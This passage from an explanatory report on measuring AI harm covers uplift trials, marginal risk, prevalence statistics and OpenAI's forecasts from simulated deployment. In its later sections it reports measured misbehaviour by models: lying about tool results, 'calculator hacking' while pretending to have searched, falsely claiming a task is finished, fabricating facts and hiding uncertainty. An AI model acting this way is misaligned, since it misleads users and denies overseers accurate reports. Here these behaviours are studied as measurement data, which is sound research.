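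One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The novices also failed to make full use of the models. On a test of practical virology, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

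A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and found that incorrect advice was frequent. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. Some of the failures belong to *c* rather than the physical stages, and they happened without any jailbreak.

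The 5.2% may become outdated as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues also show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026 models. In their example, the older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while the newer one gets both right. Current models could well provide more uplift than was found in the trial, but users would still have to complete the experiment, and nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

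### What people could do anyway

The internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' trial provides a baseline, which a prompt bank lacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference from such a baseline marginal risk. For models whose weights anyone can download, they define it as the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search.

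Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a model and 120 of them find a victim. If 100 would have done so without it, the marginal harm is 20 victims, although all 120 used the model. Comparing only existing fraudsters can miss harm by people who would not otherwise have committed fraud. If the model makes fraud so easy that another 500 people take it up and succeed at the same rate, they find 60 more victims, and the marginal harm rises to 80.

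*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend: specifying the threat model, establishing the existing risk and defences, presenting evidence of the added risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against, and stating the uncertainties. An ASR contributes little to most of these steps. StrongREJECT is an extreme case because a patient person could find the answers with a web search. A success on that bank may reveal a serious weakness in a model's safeguards, but the answer itself adds little risk.

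Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that earlier studies mostly hadn't assessed the marginal risk. They treated this as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the risk was low. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

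Estimates of a model's marginal risk can depend on the baseline. If ten similar models are on the market and each developer compares its own with the other nine, each can correctly report a marginal risk near zero, even if the ten together have made fraud much easier. Comparing a model with others is reasonable for a decision about one release, but measuring how much harm language models cause requires a comparison with a world without them.

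### When the output is the injury

Some outputs can cause harm with almost none of these steps. A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, wrongs that person even if the image is inaccurate and nobody follows instructions or buys materials. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to hurt themselves, the possible victim is already reading the message. That person may not act on it, but doing so wouldn't require a supplier or laboratory.

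*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes harm in the output itself from harm in an action, and puts both defamation and instructions for wrongdoing in the first group. That grouping works for deciding what a model should refuse, but not for counting injuries, because a defamatory text can do damage as soon as people read it, while instructions do none until somebody follows them. The paper argues that the harm in an agent's action depends on what the user authorised. An unauthorised deletion does damage as soon as the command runs, with no further human step.

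In its guidance for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic also treats directness as a separate factor. It tells Claude to weigh, among other things, how likely an action is to lead to any harm, how severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether Claude would cause it directly or through a person it had helped.

A small share of harmful outputs can cause most of the harm if few steps lie between those outputs and an injury. The example with three strata had 13,795 harmful outputs. Suppose 5% of them, or 690, lead to an injury 80% of the time, and the rest do so 1% of the time. The 690 outputs cause 552 injuries and the other 13,105 cause 131. The rate of harmful outputs is a fair approximation of the rate of harm for the first kind, which public text banks cover least well, but it is a hundred times too high for the second.

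Catastrophic harms are different again. The chain to a biological attack is long, but one completed attack would be enough. Suppose people obtain 10,000 useful answers about such weapons in a year, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack. The chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

Recorded harm would then be zero in 99 years out of 100, so a count of past attacks would be almost useless for managing the risk. The number of useful answers is a better guide, because halving it would halve the risk to about 0.5%. This assumes that the remaining answers are no more dangerous on average than the ones that safeguards prevented. If safeguards mostly discourage people who are just curious, while determined people still get through, the number of answers could fall by half with hardly any change in the risk.

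## Measuring misuse and failure rates in deployed systems

Measuring how often a deployed model gives harmful answers requires examining real use. A developer first chooses whether to count messages, conversations or users. It then draws a representative sample, in which every unit has a known chance of selection, and labels each item. It corrects the resulting rate for labelling errors and reports it with a range that reflects the sample size. Social media companies have published such rates for years, and their experience shows how these measurements can go wrong.

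### Prevalence on social platforms

Meta defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of content views on Facebook or Instagram that showed content violating its rules. It counts views because some posts reach far more people than others. Reviewers label a sample of views. Two reviewers may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta reports a 95% range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare for the sample to contain enough cases.

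Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63% to 0.72% at the end of 2017.

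These rates can change even if users see the same content. In late 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube's rate rose slightly in early 2025 after the platform tightened its gambling policy.

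Meta's figures also exclude private messages, the part of its services most like a conversation with a chatbot. An AI developer therefore has to measure the kind of traffic that Meta leaves out.

### The low-base-rate problem

Suppose 0.01% of a chatbot's conversations involve misuse. To estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, people would have to read about 960,000 randomly chosen conversations. Few developers would pay for that, and many users would object, so developers usually use an automatic classifier instead.

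The classifier's sensitivity is the share of misuse it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Suppose these are 90% and 99.9%, and it classifies a million conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

The classifier flags 0.11% of conversations, eleven times the true rate of misuse, and only 8% of those it flags are misuse. This is because it wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, and there are nearly 10,000 harmless conversations for every case of misuse.

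OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates in the same post that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, also one in 10,000, indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

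Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening. If *A* is the share of conversations that the classifier flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity, then

prevalence = (*A* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the earlier correction for a judge's errors in an attack success rate (ASR), written with specificity in place of the false positive rate. In the example,

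(0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate of 0.01%.

The correction worked because the example supplied the exact specificity. A developer has to estimate it, and a tiny error ruins the result.

| Specificity that the developer assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.066% |
| 99.91% | 0.021% |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 0.010% |
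| 99.89% | −0.001% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Sensitivity matters much less. A developer who assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would get 0.011%. On a prompt bank with a true success rate of 30%, the same error in specificity would change the corrected ASR by less than 0.01 percentage points, so testers of prompt banks rarely have to worry about it.

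The developer would need people to check about 384,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points. It couldn't rely on that figure for long, because specificity depends on what harmless users are doing. If crime fiction became more popular, an unchanged classifier might wrongly flag more conversations.

### Stratified sampling

A better approach is to use the classifier to select conversations for people to read, and have those people judge what counts as misuse. The flagged and unflagged conversations then form two strata.

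In the example, reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations and find the 90 real cases. If their labels are right, prevalence is at least 0.009%, regardless of the classifier's specificity. The reviewers then read a random 30,000 of the 998,910 unflagged conversations, which contain the 10 cases that the classifier missed. They have a 74% chance of finding none. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01% for prevalence among unflagged conversations, so overall prevalence is between 0.009% and about 0.019%. In total, the reviewers read about 31,000 conversations instead of 960,000.

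If one case does turn up among the 30,000, it counts as about 33 cases in the whole unflagged stratum. That raises the estimate by more than a third, to 123 cases in a million, or 0.0123%. It therefore helps to use a classifier that flags broadly, so that very little misuse is left in the largest stratum.

YouTube divides its videos into four levels of risk and a fifth group without a score. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) illustrates the method with a hypothetical day on which YouTube samples 4,000 views.

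| Stratum | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | About 24 |

The estimate weights each stratum's rate by its share of all views:

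0.80 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% + 0.04 × 0.25% = 0.20%.

Without the weights, 24 violations in 4,000 views would give a rate of 0.6%, three times too high. Reading an attack success rate as a prevalence is a more extreme version of this mistake, because a prompt bank samples only from the riskiest strata and has no weights.

Stratified sampling makes YouTube's estimate more precise. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match that precision. YouTube also revises the sample sizes every day, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

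Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review, which found the method sound. Barnett did not have access to the underlying data and did not assess the quality of the reviewers' labels. The review's conclusion gives YouTube's rate as about 0.01%, but its table gives 0.18%.

Platforms have begun to replace some of the human labels too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines a sample that a classifier helps to choose with labels from a language model, so that platforms can update their figures often. The low-base-rate problem can return here. If a language model wrongly labelled 0.1% of the 30,000 unflagged conversations in the example, it would report 30 false cases, which weighting would turn into about 1,000. People could recheck those 30 in a few hours, but that would not reveal any cases the model had missed.

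### Flagged shares in public chat logs

Outsiders can't sample a developer's traffic, so for several years the best public evidence came from three collections of conversations with free chatbots.

ToxicChat, which Lin and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 10,000 prompts that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-weight model. An automatic filter set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless, and people labelled the rest. About 7% of all the prompts were toxic, and about 2% were jailbreak attempts. Existing toxicity detectors, most of which were trained on social media posts, missed many of the toxic prompts.

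Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that Kaur later compared with AdvBench. The tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, most often for sexual content. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues' collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, at least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of users' messages and 7% of the chatbot's replies.

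These percentages are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% in the example, so false flags distort them less. If 1% of harmless conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M had set off the filter, most of the flagged conversations would still be harmful. The larger problem is who the users were. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, if they agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. That offer would appeal to people who wanted explicit stories anonymously and put off a company with confidential documents.

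The flags also don't correspond closely to harm. A filter for toxic language will flag a violent short story and miss a polite request for help with a scam. Researchers can still replay WildChat's prompts with newer models, but the percentages flagged are a poor guide to misuse of commercial chatbots in 2026.

### Users in distress on ChatGPT

OpenAI's October 2025 post gives rates for three kinds of sensitive conversation on ChatGPT, by weekly user and by message.

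| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls all these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

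None of the figures in the table is a failure rate. For example, the table counts a message that mentions suicide even if the reply is excellent. For failures in real traffic, OpenAI published only relative changes between its August 2025 model and an updated version.

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses on difficult test conversations | Fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% |
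| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The test figures are calculated from the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards, which rose from 27% to 92%, from 77% to 91% and from 50% to 97%. After the update, the failure rate on psychosis and mania was 11% of its old level in the tests but 35% of its old level in real traffic. A difficult test set can therefore give a wrong estimate of the size of an improvement as well as the level of failure. For suicide and self-harm, the traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time.

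The updated model fell short on 9% of the difficult suicide conversations, and 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying these rates would give 45 bad replies per million messages. The true number is probably lower, unless OpenAI's system misses many of the relevant messages, because the 9% comes from challenging prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns, as the company's later cards do, that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

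Even experts disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated responses to people in serious distress, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Rogan and Gladen's statistical correction can't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that each case has a correct label.

### Anthropic's Clio and the study of disempowerment

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without identifying details. To protect people's privacy, Clio leaves out groups that are too small. Clio is good for discovering kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. To estimate how common one kind is, a model must also apply a fixed definition of it to every conversation in a sample.

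Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't their own, or with actions that go against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages in full over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and the users appeared to send them almost unchanged.

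The most common severe form was the potential to distort a person's beliefs about reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom reveals what a user values or does afterwards. They found some people who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others who sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it. Some of the potential therefore turns into harm, but these cases are not enough to estimate how much.

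The study also reports that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, which aren't a random sample. Sharma and colleagues say that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

### Published rates compared

The newest failure rate from a major developer is OpenAI's forecast of harassment violations for GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted earlier. Developers rarely publish absolute post-release rates for such failures.

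| Data | Unit | Rate | Source of the labels | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, 2023 | User prompts | About 7% toxic | People and a filter | Attempts, loosely defined |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | Conversations | About 5% flagged | One filter | Attempts and failures together |
| WildChat, 2023–2024 | User messages | About 10% flagged | Either of two filters | Attempts, loosely defined |
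| WildChat, 2023–2024 | Chatbot replies | About 7% flagged | Either of two filters | Failures, loosely defined |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Weekly users | 0.07% to 0.15% for each sign | OpenAI's detection system | User distress or reliance |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages | 0.01% to 0.05% for each sign | OpenAI's detection system | User distress or reliance |
| Claude.ai, January 2026 | Conversations | Under 0.1% with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude, through Clio | Risk of harm from the conversation |
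| Claude.ai, January 2026 | Conversations | About 0.3% with severe vulnerability | Claude, through Clio | User distress |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Turns | 0.0086% harassment violations | Automatic, on simulated replies | Failures, as a forecast |

The highest rate in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, but the users, units and definitions all changed over the three years, so the difference does not show a thousandfold improvement in chatbot safety. For example, WildChat's filters covered many kinds of content, while the last row covers only harassment. None of the rates for current commercial systems counts attempts at misuse, so none can serve as the base rate needed to turn an ASR into an estimate of prevalence.

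### What usage data miss

Most published rates describe consumer use. Sharma and colleagues studied consumer conversations on Claude.ai, so their sample leaves out companies that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Developers promise many business customers more privacy, and keep no record of some of these customers' prompts. Samples may also leave out users who opt out of data use, and people with something to hide have an extra reason to opt out.

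Suppose a developer can sample from only 60% of its conversations and finds misuse in 0.01% of the sample. If the rate is the same in the other 40%, the overall rate is 0.01%. If the rate there is 0.1%, the overall rate is 0.046%, nearly five times as high. A larger sample from the first 60% would make the 0.01% estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the other 40%.

Nobody receives logs from the open-weight models that people run on their own computers. If a developer bans a group of scammers and they move to an open-weight model, the misuse rate the developer measures will fall, even though the number of victims may not change.

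Some misuse, such as writing letters for a romance scam, also looks innocent. If reviewers recognise 500 of 10,000 such conversations, the measured rate will be a twentieth of the true one. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't fix this, because a developer estimates the classifier's sensitivity by comparing its flags with the reviewers' labels. A classifier that found the same 500 cases would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

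Safeguards can cause low rates of recorded misuse. People who expect a refusal or a ban may never attempt misuse, so they don't appear in the logs as misusers. If a developer removed its filters because it saw little misuse, the people those filters had deterred could start trying.

Finally, outsiders have to trust the developer's count because they can't repeat the measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the definitions, samples and classifiers behind the figures above. A review like Barnett's would help, although it checked only YouTube's method. Independent reviewers could provide a stronger check by labeling a random sample of the conversations, under strict privacy rules, and comparing the result with the published rate.

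### Small percentages and large numbers

Critics of prevalence figures object that a small percentage can make a large problem look trivial. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a news article about OpenAI's estimates, puts the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at roughly 560,000 people a week. The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning equals 1.2 million of the same 800 million weekly users. Meta itself acknowledges that a small prevalence can correspond to a large impact when the number of views is large.

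The objection is right about the presentation, and a developer could easily meet it by publishing the total as well as the rate. YouTube did not do this when it introduced its violative view rate in 2021. CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed* pointed out that the company had never disclosed its total views, so nobody outside could work out how many times people watched rule-breaking videos.

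The percentage also depends on whether it counts messages or users, and over what period. OpenAI's percentages are smallest when they count messages, because most people in distress also send plenty of ordinary messages. Counting users over a longer period gives a larger share. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and the user base stays the same, the share over a year could be from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8%, if nobody shows them in more than one week.

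A rate can also fall while the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs in 10 million messages, a prevalence of 0.01%. If students then send another 10 million harmless messages about homework, the prevalence halves. Conversely, a model whose users double in number will probably produce more harmful outputs even if it has become somewhat safer for each of them. Rates are therefore better for measuring how a typical message or user fares, and counts for estimating how many people may need help.

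## Predicting deployment rates before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can only forecast how often it will fail in real use. It can base the forecast on the new model's scores on hard prompts, the old model's failure rates in real use, or a simulation in which the new model replies to old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared all three kinds of forecast with the failure rates OpenAI later measured in ChatGPT. Their paper is an unusually direct test of whether results on hard prompts predict how common failures are in real use.

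### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, have another model grade the replies, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
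5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The rate to be predicted, *r*(*X*), is how often a new model *X* misbehaves in a given way once it is in use. The forecast is *r*(*X*→*Y*), the rate at which *X* misbehaves in that way when it continues the old model *Y*'s conversations. If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 0.02% of replies.

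The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all reasoning versions. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as inventing facts. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and the coding agent Codex, as well as OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat.

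### Hard prompts as predictors

OpenAI picked its challenging prompts from real traffic because earlier models handled them badly. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. The simplest forecast is that a new model will fail more often in real use than the old one if it fails more of these prompts. Three changes of model across nine categories gave 27 chances to test this.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Challenging prompts right | Simulation right |
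|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 7 (54%) | 12 (92%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 (64%) | 8 (57%) |

The gap in the first row comes from five cases in two categories, extremism and help with violent crime. In the three extremism cases, every model had passed every challenging prompt, so the scores were tied, and a tie counted as wrong. Without those three, the challenging prompts were right in 7 cases out of 10 and the simulation in 9, so 54% is too low as a general estimate of the challenging prompts' accuracy. The ties are still a weakness, because extremist output in real use rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 while neither model failed any of the challenging prompts in that category.

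Forecasting an actual rate is harder. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted

log *q* = α log *x* + β

to the three earlier models, where *x* is the share of challenging prompts that a model failed and *q* is its failure rate in real use. They then put in GPT-5.4's *x* and read off the forecast. This fits two parameters to three points, so a chance pattern can easily mislead it. Sexual content is a good example:

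| Model | Challenging prompts failed | Violations per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 (forecast: 53.9) |

Among the first three models, those that failed more of the challenging prompts produced violations less often in real use, so the fitted line slopes downward. GPT-5.4 failed more of the prompts, so the line predicted a large fall in violations, but they rose.

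The next table gives the forecasts for all nine categories, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation | Challenging prompts | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
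| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

Simulation predicted deployment rates more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories. The prompts did especially badly on non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 passed all of them, so the formula gave a forecast sixteen times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was also more accurate than using the challenging prompts in five of the nine.

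Williams and colleagues tested whether simulation's lead could be due to chance. They took the difference between the two methods' accuracy scores in each category and recalculated the average lead for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. If the methods were equally good, each combination would be equally likely. In 24 of the 512 combinations, simulation's average lead was at least as large as the real one (*p* = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

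GPT-5.4's rates in real traffic also show that no single factor converts results on challenging prompts into prevalence. Its failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times its rate in real traffic for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and more than 1,200 times for violence. Errors in the simulation can't explain these differences, because the real-traffic rates were measured directly.

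### Assuming that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues also predicted that simulation would be more accurate than assuming each failure stays as common as it was with the previous model. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

The score for a forecast *p*, when *K* of *N* real replies contain the misbehaviour, is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

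and lower is better. It penalises a forecast for making the observed count surprising, which is reasonable, but it gives common failures far more influence than rare ones. Simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 322 and GPT-5.2's was 268. That one miss cost about 70 times as much as simulation gained on extremism, and without it simulation would have had the better average. So the negative result is fragile too.

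Other measures suggest that the two methods were about equally accurate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates were off by about the same factor. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

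Simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the old rates are bound to be off by at least 1.5-fold in every category picked for changing that much, and a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. A better argument for simulation is that old rates can't be used to predict a change. Lying about tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and simulation had forecast 198.

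The forecasts themselves went through three versions, which matters for how much confidence to put in them.

| Version | *p* against the old rates | *p* against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections made with the outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

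The researchers made the simulation more realistic between March and April. One of the later corrections fixed GPT-5.2's figure for fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that made simulation look better. The April forecasts were a fair blind test, but only the March forecasts could have informed a release decision, and those didn't significantly beat either alternative.

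### Calculator hacking and other large errors

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

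Five predictions were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. They concerned calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts, and claims by the model to have had real-world experiences. A developer deciding whether to release a model would rather the predictions were too high.

To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Each error then splits into two factors:

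*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*) = [*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*→*X*)] × [*r*(*X*→*X*) / *r*(*X*)].

The factor *r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*→*X*) measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. The factor *r*(*X*→*X*) / *r*(*X*) measures the effect of the simulator itself, which may run the model or its tools differently from the real product. The two effects can cancel, so a forecast may be right by luck. The largest errors came mostly from the simulator, and with a perfect simulator the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was simulator software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. Their explanation is plausible, but new forecasts are needed to show that the change worked.

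Predictions will still have some error because real rates change even while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions during those weeks may explain part of this variation. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

The method can't reliably detect very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Sampling methods for rare events could lower that limit, but they wouldn't help with failures that depend on a tool the old model didn't have or a jailbreak invented after release, because the old conversations contain neither.

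The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that turned up at least ten times. In 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, a misbehaviour that affects one reply in 35,000 would turn up about 20 times on average, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. They found nothing new at that level. There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive, though. The main example is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the audit would have caught before release but which was fairly common.

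### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the resulting rates with the models' rates in real use. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

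That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, about two thirds of which contain at most two user messages. WildChat is less useful for choosing between models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models in each category by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third in an otherwise identical ranking gives a correlation of 0.6. In the comparison of three models, WildChat rates correctly predicted the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

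The forecasts were much worse for six categories of failure related to tool use, such as lying about a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, since six of those eight are the tool-related ones. The 37-fold figure probably reflects a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging, so it is only safe to conclude that the tool-related forecasts were worse. Even that is a warning about forecasts for coding agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where tools matter less.

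Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of what counts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic that uses invented conversations to test for deception and other serious misbehaviour. The WildChat results and Petri scores put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

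Defenders of adversarial tests could fairly cite this result, since an artificial test built to provoke failures ranked models in nearly the same order as ordinary chat did. But the match is only in the order of the models, and we can't infer from it how often either kind of failure occurs. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case the similar rankings are weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Another judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

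### Simulating tools

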